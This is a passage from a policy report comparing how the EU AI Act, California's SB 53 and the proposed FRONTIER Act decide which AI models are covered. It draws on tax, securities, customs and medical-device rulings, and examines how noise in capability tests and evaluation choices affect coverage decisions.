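The Commission could also designate the start-up's model in two situations. In the simpler one, the start-up never notifies the Commission. The Commission can then designate the model when it finds out, and the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the moment it met the test, not from the date of the decision. The company also risks a fine, which for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

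In the other situation, the start-up has done nothing wrong. The Commission accepts its arguments on 1 May, but the model attracts millions of users over the summer. The Commission can still designate the model, with or without a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. This time, the duties begin when the start-up learns of the decision.

For a designation of this kind, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing used in training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results and the number of users. If the compute figure isn't available, officials can look at the cost, duration or energy use of the training. According to a European Commission FAQ, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

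These criteria let regulators designate a model that needed little computing but has a large effect. They also make designation hard to predict, because the annex doesn't give thresholds or weights. For example, it lists the number of parameters as a criterion but doesn't say how many would be too many.

Suppose the Commission designates the Lyon model on 1 October 2027. The start-up can ask for a reassessment from 1 April 2028, six months later. It has to give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and decides on 1 June 2028 to keep the designation, the start-up can ask again from 1 December.

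This right covers designations under Annex XIII. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a developer whose model entered the category by passing the compute threshold and who argued unsuccessfully for an exception. That developer would have a good reason to ask again later, because the test compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a model close to the frontier in 2027 may be well behind it by 2029. The Commission might agree to reconsider, but the article doesn't oblige it to.

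Under the EU treaties, a developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it. This protects against an unlawful decision, but a court case is a slow way to settle the status of a model that its developer may replace within a year.

The Commission also has to keep its public list of systemic-risk models up to date while protecting trade secrets. The list doesn't have to include models that the Commission has exempted.

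### When someone changes the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the computing a developer uses to improve its own model counts toward the model's total. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For the Lyon model, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modification exceeds the threshold, the modified version is presumed to be a systemic-risk model too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

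If a company doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The one-third rule spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to existing models, and the Commission thinks that few modifications currently reach it. But under this rule, the same additional training can create different duties depending on who does it. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adds another 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the developer has to notify the Commission. If an unrelated company downloads the original model and adds the same amount, it has used less than a third of the original compute, so it would not normally have to notify, even though the resulting models could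 be identical. The Commission could still designate the company's model, and it describes the one-third figure as only indicative.

### What the Commission has done so far

Since 2 August 2025, the Commission can accept or reject developers' arguments and designate models. Developers who were training a systemic-risk model for the EU market on that date had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

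The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement but did not name any model that a developer had notified or contested, or that officials had designated. It therefore gives other developers no example of an argument that succeeded or failed. According to the announcement, the 60-member scientific panel had recently met for the first time, so expert alerts are very new.

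The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Their immediate purpose is to check compliance, but they could also reveal a model that a developer should have notified.

The Commission may take a while to issue more detailed rules on designation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that an internal Commission document listed the designation criteria among the less urgent rules for that year. Until the Commission returns to them, developers have to work with the general wording of Annex XIII.

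The AI Omnibus, a package that amended the EU's AI Act in 2026, did not affect this procedure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. "High-risk" is a separate category that depends on what people use a system for, such as hiring or policing. The package also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The Commission's online copy of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such marks.

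### California's definitions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a simpler test. The California Department of Technology reproduces its three definitions:

- A frontier model is a broadly capable "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing.
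- A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

The Lyon model is at a fifth of the Californian threshold, so the start-up would not be a frontier developer. The model would need another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the threshold. No official has to confirm that the start-up falls outside the law. If the state's attorney general thinks a company has wrongly left itself out, they can sue for a penalty, and a court then decides whether the law applied.

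The words "intends to use" make an early answer possible, because a company knows its intentions before it has a model to test. The definition of a developer also seems to exclude companies that make small changes to someone else's frontier model. The modified model may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but the company making the changes hasn't used that much computing itself.

Definitions this rigid can go out of date, so the law requires the department to review them every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The department can't change the definitions itself, because that would need new legislation. It accepted public comments for its first report until 1 June 2026, and the report is due by 1 January 2027.

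The department has to consider how early a developer can tell, "before beginning to train or deploy", whether it is covered, and favour definitions that allow earlier answers. It should also favour definitions that are simpler and that people outside the company can verify. It must take account of international standards and align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes.

Compute does well on the first two points but less well on outside verification. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as easy to measure and verify, which is true for someone who can see the company's records or computing bills. Members of the public usually can't see these, but they can run a benchmark on a model once it is on sale. The state's wish for early answers therefore supports using compute, while its wish for outside checks gives some support to testing what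 models can do.

The department also has to make sure that "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier. If efficient training lets developers build leading models with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, developers could still apply the present definition early and easily, but it would miss the models it was meant to cover. The criteria don't rank these aims, so the department will have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a test that developers can apply themselves.

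### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, would create federal duties for frontier developers. Its definition of a frontier model is nearly the same as California's. It gives the threshold as "10✖26" operations, evidently a misprint for 10²⁶. Every company that trains a model above that level would be a frontier developer and would have to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model.

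The bill puts heavier duties on larger companies, measuring their size over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, commission a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how it manages catastrophic risks.

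The bill's spending test covers companies that California's revenue test misses. For example, a laboratory with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP might earn $20 million a year and have spent $1.5 billion in three years. Its spending and its $60 million in revenue over the period would make it large under the bill, but its revenue would be far below California's threshold of $500 million a year. A laboratory that had spent as much but sold almost nothing would avoid the heavier duties under both the bill and California's law.

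Developers would assess themselves. They would have to repeat the calculation often, because the bill measures company size on the first day of every month. A company that becomes large would have 90 days to register, or until a year after the law's enactment if that is later. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, and the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could sue to collect it. The Commerce Department would publish a list of registered large developers, but the list would not name their models.

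A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, after public notice and comment, but would not decide which individual models are covered. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion and the reasons for it. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation is published.

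However, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. The bill requires the official to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to account for more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, but that would take a new law from Congress. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction.

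The bill's provisions on coverage, rulemaking and registration give developers no way to ask in advance whether they are covered. This gap would matter more under a capability test, but a spending test can also leave a company unsure. The bill counts money "attributable" to AI development, including security and evaluation, so a company that uses the same engineers and data centres for AI and other products would have to decide how to divide the cost. If its AI spending was close to $1 billion, it might reasonably want to know whether the Commerce Department agreed with its division before skipping registration.

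The table compares the three approaches with Executive Order 14409.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The developer first; the Commission decides on exceptions and designations | The developer; a court if the attorney general sues | The developer; a court if an attorney general sues | The NSA director, on the usual reading of the order |
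| **Test** | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; Annex XIII criteria for designation | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties based on revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
| **When** | Notification within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, often before training; no deadline for the Commission's answer | From the start of training, based on intended compute | From the start of training for compute; monthly for company size | During development if the developer asks; no deadline for an answer |
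| **How publicly** | Public threshold and a public list of models | Public thresholds | Public thresholds and a public list of registered large developers | Classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
| **Appeal** | A hearing before rejection; possible reassessment six months after designation; the EU courts | The developer can defend itself in court | The developer can defend itself in court | None under the order |

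## What did earlier advance rulings bind, and whom?

Suppose an agency decides that a developer's new coding model is not covered by its AI rules, and a rival is about to finish a very similar model. The developer wants to be sure that the agency won't change its mind after the release. The rival wants to rely on the same decision without having to request its own. The AI schemes mostly don't settle whether either can. Older American agencies have dealt with both questions for decades, and the rules differ across tax, securities, customs and medical-device law.

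### Private letter rulings in tax

*Avoiding Scandals Through Tax Rulings Transparency* (Lederman, 2023) reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, announced its programme of private letter rulings in 1953. A company that plans to split in two, for example, can use a ruling to find out how the IRS will tax the split before going ahead. Rulings also help the IRS. The official in charge of them in 1971 wrote in a letter that they reduced litigation and showed the agency what tax planning people were doing, according to testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Inspection of IRS Private Letter Rulings* (1976).

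Taxpayers can ordinarily ask only about their own tax. The IRS won't rule on hypothetical situations or compare alternative plans, and it usually turns down trade associations that ask on behalf of their members. A request has to describe the transaction completely, explain the business reasons for it and include the relevant contracts. The taxpayer signs it under penalty of perjury. The standard fee is $43,700, but someone with a gross income below $400,000 pays $3,450.

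Lawyers in the agency's Office of Chief Counsel write the answer. They contact the taxpayer within 21 days of the request reaching the right branch, and the taxpayer is entitled to one meeting. Before issuing an unfavourable answer, they tell the taxpayer and give them ten days to withdraw the request. If the taxpayer withdraws, the lawyers generally still inform the officials who would examine the tax return, unless the taxpayer has abandoned the transaction. Withdrawals keep many unfavourable answers from becoming rulings, so someone who reads only the rulings will think the agency's views are more favourable to taxpayers than they are.

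A taxpayer can normally rely on a ruling, although the IRS may revoke one that it decides was wrong. The revocation applies to past transactions if the taxpayer left out or misstated important facts, or if the facts turned out differently. Otherwise it generally doesn't, as long as the law hasn't changed and the taxpayer asked for the ruling beforehand and relied on it in good faith. A taxpayer who needs more certainty can ask for a closing agreement, which is final unless someone shows fraud, malfeasance or a misstatement of an important fact.

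Other taxpayers may not rely on the ruling, even if they are in the same industry with the same facts. However, in *IBM v. United States* (1965), a court gave IBM some benefit from its competitor's ruling.

### How tax rulings became public

For about two decades the IRS published only a small share of its letter rulings. One commissioner told senators that a taxpayer who asks for a ruling "bares his financial soul". Lederman also cites the less noble reason that keeping a ruling private limited its scope and therefore the agency's own risk.

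Tax lawyers told each other about the rulings they had obtained, so the rulings were never secret from everyone. Martin Ginsburg, who chaired the New York State Bar Association's tax section, told the Senate Finance Committee about a meeting where a panel of lawyers discussed recent rulings. The head of the IRS, who had arrived early, sat in the audience taking notes. He later said he had learned more about his agency's current ruling policies that morning than in the previous six months in Washington.

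In February 1972, Tax Analysts and Advocates asked the IRS for its rulings on which processes count as mining, which affects how much mining companies can deduct. The IRS refused. It argued that the Freedom of Information Act required it to disclose only interpretations that served as precedents, and that it never cited old rulings in new ones. Tax Notes (2000) reproduces the 1973 judgment, in which the court found that IRS staff did use old rulings. They kept the important ones in a "reference" file, which they had called the "precedent" file until 1967, and consulted it when similar questions came up. The court concluded that a body of "private law" had developed, available to people who could afford the right advisers.

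The appeals court agreed in 1974 that the IRS had to disclose the letter rulings. Its decision, reproduced in Tax Notes' *FOIA Requires Disclosure of Letter Rulings*, let the agency remove confidential business information and withhold technical advice memoranda, in which headquarters tells local officials how to treat a particular tax return. In *Tax Analysts & Advocates v. IRS* (1975), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the decision as covering unpublished letter rulings in general.

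In 1976, Congress enacted Section 6110 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, which requires the IRS to open its rulings to the public after removing names, trade secrets and classified information. The IRS normally does this about three months after telling the taxpayer what it intends to disclose, and the taxpayer can ask for a delay if the transaction isn't finished. If an outsider contacts the IRS about a pending ruling, the published copy has to mention the contact. A court can order the agency to reveal the taxpayer's name if there is evidence of undue influence.

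The same section generally bars anyone from using or citing a ruling as precedent, unless the Treasury provides otherwise by regulation. So the public can read the IRS's reasoning but can't demand the same treatment. The IRS's *Written Determinations*, the online list where the agency posts new documents every Friday, repeats this restriction.

Tax Analysts had wanted more than publication. According to Ginsburg, it argued that it could collect every new ruling request on Monday mornings and advise the IRS on how to answer. He thought this would turn each request into "a little town meeting" and cause long delays. Congress let outsiders see the request and supporting papers only after the ruling, though Ginsburg had recommended keeping those papers private.

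The IRS also publishes a list each year of questions it won't answer. It never rules on some, rules on others only for "unique and compelling reasons", and has put a third group on hold while it studies the issue. For 2026, it added several questions about when construction of a project began, which can decide whether a clean-hydrogen plant or a chip factory gets a tax credit. The agency may also decline a question for lack of resources, but then it must treat others who ask the same question consistently.

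If AI law worked this way, the developer of the coding model could rely on its ruling as long as it had described the model accurately. But the IRS retroactively revokes a ruling on a continuing activity if the important facts change, so a developer that made its model much better at hacking in June could lose protection it thought it still had. The rival would have to pay for its own ruling, though it could read a redacted copy of the first one.

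Redaction would also protect AI developers less than it protects taxpayers. Many companies reorganise themselves, so removing the name usually hides which one asked for a ruling. Few developers train frontier models, so a description detailed enough to be useful would often identify the one that asked. It would be easier to copy the practice of listing questions the agency won't answer. For example, the agency could refuse to predict whether a model will still be among the most advanced in a year, but agree to say how a developer should count its training compute.

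### No-action letters in securities law

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, offers a weaker assurance called a no-action letter. A company or its lawyer describes the company's plan to the staff of an SEC division and asks for a letter confirming that they would not recommend enforcement action. No law obliges the staff to reply, and in 2025 they stopped answering most requests about shareholder proposals.

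The letter expresses the staff's views, based on the facts the company gave them. It doesn't bind the commissioners, who can still bring a case, and it doesn't stop a private investor from suing. The staff can also change their view later without holding a hearing or asking for public comments.

Lawyers still study these letters closely. The SEC publishes them, and its *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* sorts one division's letters by subject. If a published letter lets one broker do something, another broker planning exactly the same thing has little reason to expect trouble from the people who wrote it, and over the years this confidence has made the letters seem like law.

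Nagy (1998), in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, found that courts had variously described the letters as law, orders, rulings, informal opinions and decisions about whether to prosecute. Many courts accepted the staff's reading as if the full Commission had adopted it, without analysing the rule themselves. Nagy argued that this automatic deference was unwarranted and that courts should examine a letter properly before relying on it. Her objection is strong, because the commissioners may never have considered the point and the people affected had no chance to argue against it.

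The informality can also hurt people who have come to depend on the letters. In 1992 the staff told the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel that it could leave out a shareholder proposal against discrimination towards gay employees. The letter also announced that companies could now generally exclude proposals about employment policy. Institutional investors sued, arguing that the SEC should have asked for public comments first. The Second Circuit ruled against them in *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* (1995) because the letter was non-binding. Because the letter had so little formal force, the staff could in effect change the policy for every listed company by writing to one of them.

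A similar complaint later reached another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, in a business-backed challenge. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which often sues federal agencies, told the court that agencies can "effectively bind private parties" through such letters, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions*. The group was especially concerned about letters that contradict an agency's earlier position without explaining why.

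A no-action letter is worth having only if the agency could otherwise take action. California's attorney general, for example, could promise not to sue over a particular model. The voluntary federal scheme has no penalty to waive, so officials would have to promise something else, such as not asking the developer to delay the model's release. It would also matter who signed the letter, because a favourable one from staff at the government's civilian testing centre wouldn't prevent the director of the National Security Agency from labelling the model as covered.

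The rival with the similar model would probably rely on the letter anyway, and would probably be safe until the staff changed their position. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training may want firmer assurance.

### Customs classification rulings

The duty on imported goods depends on how Customs and Border Protection classifies them. An importer, or anyone else with a direct interest, can ask for a ruling before the goods arrive. The request describes the goods, what they are made of and how people use them, and often includes a sample. Specialists in New York answer most of the routine questions, and lawyers at headquarters handle the harder ones.

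A customs ruling binds customs officers at every American port until the agency changes it. It covers only goods identical to the sample or the description, and under the regulations other importers should not rely on it. On paper, a customs ruling therefore gives outsiders as little assurance as a tax ruling does.

In practice it gives them more, for two reasons. The agency puts its rulings in a free, searchable public database online, usually with the importer's name and the reasons for the classification. And under 19 U.S.C. 1625, before the agency can change or revoke a ruling that has been in effect for at least 60 days, it has to publish the proposed change, allow at least 30 days for comments, publish a final decision within 30 days after that, and wait another 60 days. For example, if the agency published a proposal on 1 March, took comments until 31 March and published its decision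 on the last permitted day, 30 April, the change would take effect on 29 June.

The same procedure applies when the agency wants to change how it has been treating "substantially identical transactions", even if the importer never had a ruling. A competitor who has imported the same kind of goods for years may therefore be entitled to a warning and a chance to object. The agency can still change the classification, but the warning gives the competitor enough time to change suppliers or renegotiate a contract.

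Congress added the comment procedure in December 1993. In January of that year, Customs had decided that day planners imported by Mead, an American company, were bound diaries, which carried a 4% duty. The planners were ring binders with a calendar and room for notes and addresses, and until then Customs had let them in duty-free for several years. Mead objected that they were neither bound nor diaries, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court.

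In *United States v. Mead* (2001), eight of the nine justices held that courts did not have to accept Customs' classification of Mead's goods just because it was a reasonable reading of the law. Customs had issued the ruling letter without public comment, the ruling did not bind other importers, and 46 offices were producing at least 10,000 such letters a year. The justices thought it unlikely that Congress wanted each letter to have the force of law. They held that courts should instead give a ruling as much weight as its reasoning deserves. The lower court then reconsidered the case and sided with Mead.

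American courts have since become even less deferential. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, even one reached through a formal procedure. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026) describes a case in which judges threw out a finding of liability because a court should have decided for itself what "investment adviser" means. Courts would treat an AI agency's interpretation of a statute the same way. The agency's findings of fact, such as how a model scored on a test, would be easier to defend, because *Loper Bright* was about who decides what the law means.

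An AI agency that copied the customs system could ask for the model itself, as customs officers ask for a sample, and publish its reasons. The requirement that the goods be identical would be harder to copy. An importer may bring in the same shoe for years, but a developer might update its model every month, and under a strict reading the first update would end the ruling's protection. The agency could state in the ruling which changes would require a new request, such as adding more than a certain amount of training or giving the model new tools.

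### De Novo classification of medical devices

The fourth design goes furthest in letting other people use an answer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and makers of class III devices usually must go through a demanding approval process. By law, a new type of device starts in class III, however harmless, if nothing similar is on the market. Without an exception, the maker of a simple but novel device could face the same process as the maker of a heart valve.

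Congress created the exception, known as the De Novo route, in 1997. At first a maker could use it only after the FDA had rejected a claim that its device was equivalent to an existing one, but since 2012 makers have been able to apply directly. The maker submits test results, describes the risks and proposes ways to control them. The FDA then decides whether the device can safely go in class I or II or must stay in class III.

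When the FDA grants a request, it creates a new category of device, announces it in the Federal Register, and lists any special requirements that devices in the category must meet. A later maker can then show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the first, which normally means that it has the same purpose and any technical differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA still has to agree, but the later maker no longer has to argue about which class the device belongs in.

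In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, AI software that examines retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The decision created a category for retinal diagnostic software, with requirements including clinical performance data and a plan for handling software changes. Another company later brought its product, EyeArt, to market by comparison with IDx-DR.

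The first applicant has to collect the evidence that a new category is safe, which spares its competitors much of that work. Its application fee is also more than six times the fee for a later device that claims equivalence. Getting to market first and having some influence over the requirements may be worth the expense, but a small company could reasonably decide to wait for another company to apply first.

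The FDA can move a category to a different class if it learns something new, but it must first publish a proposed order, convene an expert panel and consider public comments. This process warns everyone who has built a product for the category, but it also makes the agency slow to correct a mistake.

The EU's AI Act starts out like the De Novo system, because the developer of a model above the compute threshold has to argue for an exception. But when the Commission accepts the arguments, only that model leaves the category. Suppose the Commission exempted a very large model because it could only predict the weather. A De Novo system would turn that decision into a public category of weather models, perhaps on the condition that they can't write code or use outside tools. The next weather service could then show that its model fits the description, without having to establish again that such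 models differ from ChatGPT.

A category like this works best when it exempts models because of a stable feature. It would work badly for a general-purpose chatbot that was exempt because it was slightly weaker than its competitors, since the developer could release a stronger version that still fit the description.

The table sets out the four designs by the same steps.

| | Tax letter ruling | SEC no-action letter | Customs ruling | De Novo decision |
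|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asks** | A taxpayer, about its own tax | A company or its lawyer | An importer or someone else with a direct interest | The maker of a new type of device |
| **Facts given** | A full account of the transaction, under penalty of perjury | A description of the planned conduct | A description of the goods, often with a sample | Test results, risks and proposed controls |
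| **Who answers** | Lawyers in the Office of Chief Counsel | Staff of an SEC division | Specialists in New York or lawyers at headquarters | The FDA |
| **Is the agency bound?** | Mostly, if the facts were accurate | No | Yes, until it changes the ruling | Yes, until it reclassifies the device |
| **Can others rely on it?** | No | Not formally, though many do | Not formally, but they may get notice of a change | Yes, by showing that their device is equivalent |
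| **How does it end?** | A letter, new published guidance or a change in the law, usually without affecting past transactions | The staff change their view | Public notice, comments and a 60-day wait | A proposed order, an expert panel and public comments |

### The case for precedent

Most obviously, precedent saves people from asking the same question again. The IRS estimates that the paperwork for its rulings takes the average applicant 80 hours. At that rate, if ten developers each asked how to count the compute used to generate training data, they would spend about 800 hours on their requests, and the agency would have to write ten answers. If the first answer applied to everyone, the other nine developers could read it instead. Smaller companies would gain the most because they are the least able to pay for a request or for a law firm to track other companies' requests.

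Precedent also makes favouritism harder. Ginsburg didn't believe that the IRS favoured the well-connected, but he told the senators that a surprisingly generous private ruling could make people wonder who the taxpayer's brother-in-law was. Outsiders can notice such a ruling if it is published. If it also sets a precedent, a competitor can ask for the same treatment, and the agency has to either give it or explain the difference.

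The Commerce Department was not bound by a rule like the one in customs law when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Such a rule would have required it to publish its change of position on remote access to software, and let other companies comment, before applying the new position to Anthropic.

That rule would have ruled out an urgent response, though, because the customs procedure takes at least 90 days and the whole Anthropic episode lasted 18. An agency that believes a model is helping people break into hospitals can't wait three months to say so. A sensible version for AI would let the agency depart from a precedent immediately in an emergency, but require it to publish its reasons soon afterwards and decide within a fixed time whether the change is permanent.

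### The case against precedent

Precedent can preserve an agency's first decisions, which it makes when it knows least. A well-known example from device law involved the ordinary equivalence route, not De Novo. In 1999 Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a mesh implant for incontinence, because of complications in patients. By then the FDA had cleared another company's sling by comparison with ProteGen. Further slings reached the market by comparison with that second one, and the recall did not affect any of these clearances.

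If a rule compares models with the frontier, even correct AI precedents would go out of date as the frontier moves. A developer whose model was ruled covered in March could fairly complain if the agency still used that decision as a guide a year later. If the rule instead sets a fixed level of danger, an old decision should stay useful for longer, because better competitors don't make a model any less able to write a computer virus.

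This is a reason to be selective about which decisions become precedent. A decision about method, such as whether to test a model with its safety filters switched off, can apply to many kinds of later models, while a decision that one model with a particular score falls outside the rules is much less useful for judging the next model. An agency could treat decisions about method as binding until it announces a change, and give decisions about individual models an expiry date.

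Precedent may also make officials more cautious. An official whose letter will guide a whole industry has to consider how others will use each sentence, not just the facts of one company. They may take longer, answer more narrowly or prefer not to answer at all. Ropes & Gray's *Amy Longo comments on financial regulators use of no action letters* (2023) anticipated that agencies would react similarly to the lawsuits over no-action letters, adding internal reviews and more reasoning to make the letters easier to defend. More reasoning helps readers, but it takes staff time that is also needed for general guidance. Rubin (1989), in *Report on Modification of Ruling Procedures and Other Taxpayer Guidance Programs*, was already urging the IRS to shift some staff time from private rulings to general guidance.

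The evidence on this point is limited. Lederman concludes that American data do not support the argument that publishing tax rulings would discourage taxpayers from asking for them. But the United States made its rulings public while barring their use as precedent, so its experience is better evidence about publicity than about binding effect. The IRS might have become much more guarded if every letter had bound it to treat other taxpayers the same way.

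A further objection is that the first developer to ask will describe the issue in the way that suits its own model, with nobody else there to disagree. If Google obtained a ruling on how to test models that run many copies of themselves at once, a start-up with a different design might have to use a test that makes its model look more dangerous than it is. Campaigners for stricter rules might object that the test was too easy. Letting all of them take part in the original request would bring back Ginsburg's town meeting, along with the delay.

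The agency could avoid most of that delay by giving the developer its answer first and deciding later whether the answer should apply to others. The coding model's developer would get a binding ruling in March and could then release the model. The agency would publish as much of its reasoning as secrecy allowed, take comments from the rival and anyone else, and announce in June which parts it would follow in future cases. If the comments revealed a mistake, the agency could correct it for later models and leave the first developer's ruling in place, unless the mistake was dangerous enough to justify revoking it.

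## Can a capability test settle whether one model is covered?

A tax ruling rests on facts the taxpayer already knows, and a taxpayer who misstates them may lose the ruling's protection. An AI developer can describe how it trained a model, but nobody knows what the model can do until someone tests it, and the test gives only an estimate. Even an honest developer can therefore get a ruling based on a mistake.

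A capability test can settle whether a model is covered if the model is well above or below the threshold and the agency first decides exactly what it is testing. Close to the threshold, the result depends partly on chance.

### Which version of the model

Developers save many versions of a model during training and sometimes give several of them the same name. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into, and on a second simulation called "Cooling Tower". AISI reported that the first version completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete "Cooling Tower". It reported that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities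 overhyped?*, Ho attributes some of the public disagreement about the model to observers having tested different versions.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Even if both versions had the same success rate of about 45% on "The Last Ones", a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 would appear about a quarter of the time.

An agency can avoid confusion over names by recording a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. The hash identifies what the agency tested, but it is too strict to define "the same model" for legal purposes, because even a trivial correction would produce a different hash.

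### Tools and computing budget

Modern tests let a model work for a long time, running programs and correcting its mistakes, until it reaches a token limit. That limit can greatly affect the result. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated the longest hacking tasks that one recent model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. If a rule covered models that could handle two-hour tasks, this model would be covered only if it were tested at the higher limit.

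The lower limit is a realistic choice. AISI used it in 2026 for a test of 70 hacking tasks with five attempts at each.

A larger token budget raises scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than testers usually allow. Scores rose by an average of about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning. They also rose by about 12 points on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but that figure is very uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems.

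The same researchers let models submit more than one answer, which raised average scores by between 6 and 17 points depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. An agency should therefore test models under the conditions a real user would have. A hacker can usually tell whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so a hacking test should give the model that information too.

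The budget should also reflect what an attacker could afford. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A criminal could easily pay for the higher limit, so a test that stopped at 10 million would miss abilities that matter. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the agency knows only that the model is at least that capable.

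### Safeguards and later training

The American and British testing centres, CAISI and UK AISI, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared it with American models whose safeguards had been switched off. The most capable of these models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The assessment includes no scores for the public versions of the American models, which have safeguards and would presumably have refused some of the tasks.

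Switching the safeguards off is the right choice for a coverage test if coverage depends on what a model could do. With them on, a model that refused most of the tasks would look weak, however good it was at hacking. But the agency needs the developer's help to test a closed model this way, because outsiders can't switch off its safeguards.

Deciding when later training produces a new model is harder. Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide, as in the one-third rule in the EU's guidelines. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another compute test in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

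The amount of compute used to train a model further is a poor guide to whether an old test result still holds. A short round of training on hacking exercises could change a model's score on a hacking test more than a much longer round on poetry. President Biden's order on AI dealt with this by including models that "could be easily modified" to reach a dangerous level of performance. An agency using that wording would have to try some modifications itself, which makes the test more realistic but gives testers more to disagree about.

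A workable definition could combine the two approaches by treating the model as the same one until its developer had added a set amount of training, or until a short repeat of the test showed a clear improvement. Changing the tools would leave the model the same but might still require a new test, because the first result applied only to the tools the agency had used.

### How much depends on luck

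Suppose the agency's rule covers any model that completes at least 50% of 200 tasks. The tasks are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't make success on another more likely. A model with a 48% chance of completing each task should fall outside the rule.

On average the model will complete 96 tasks, but the number will vary from one test to the next. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation:

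√(200 × 0.48 × 0.52) ≈ 7.1 tasks.

The model needs 100 successes to be covered, only four more than its average. Because successes come in whole numbers, the calculation uses 99.5, halfway between a pass and a fail:

(99.5 − 96) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations.

About 31% of results will be at least that far above the average, so the agency will wrongly find the model covered about that often.

Now suppose two developers submit models that both have this 48% success rate. They get different answers if the first is covered and the second isn't, or the other way round:

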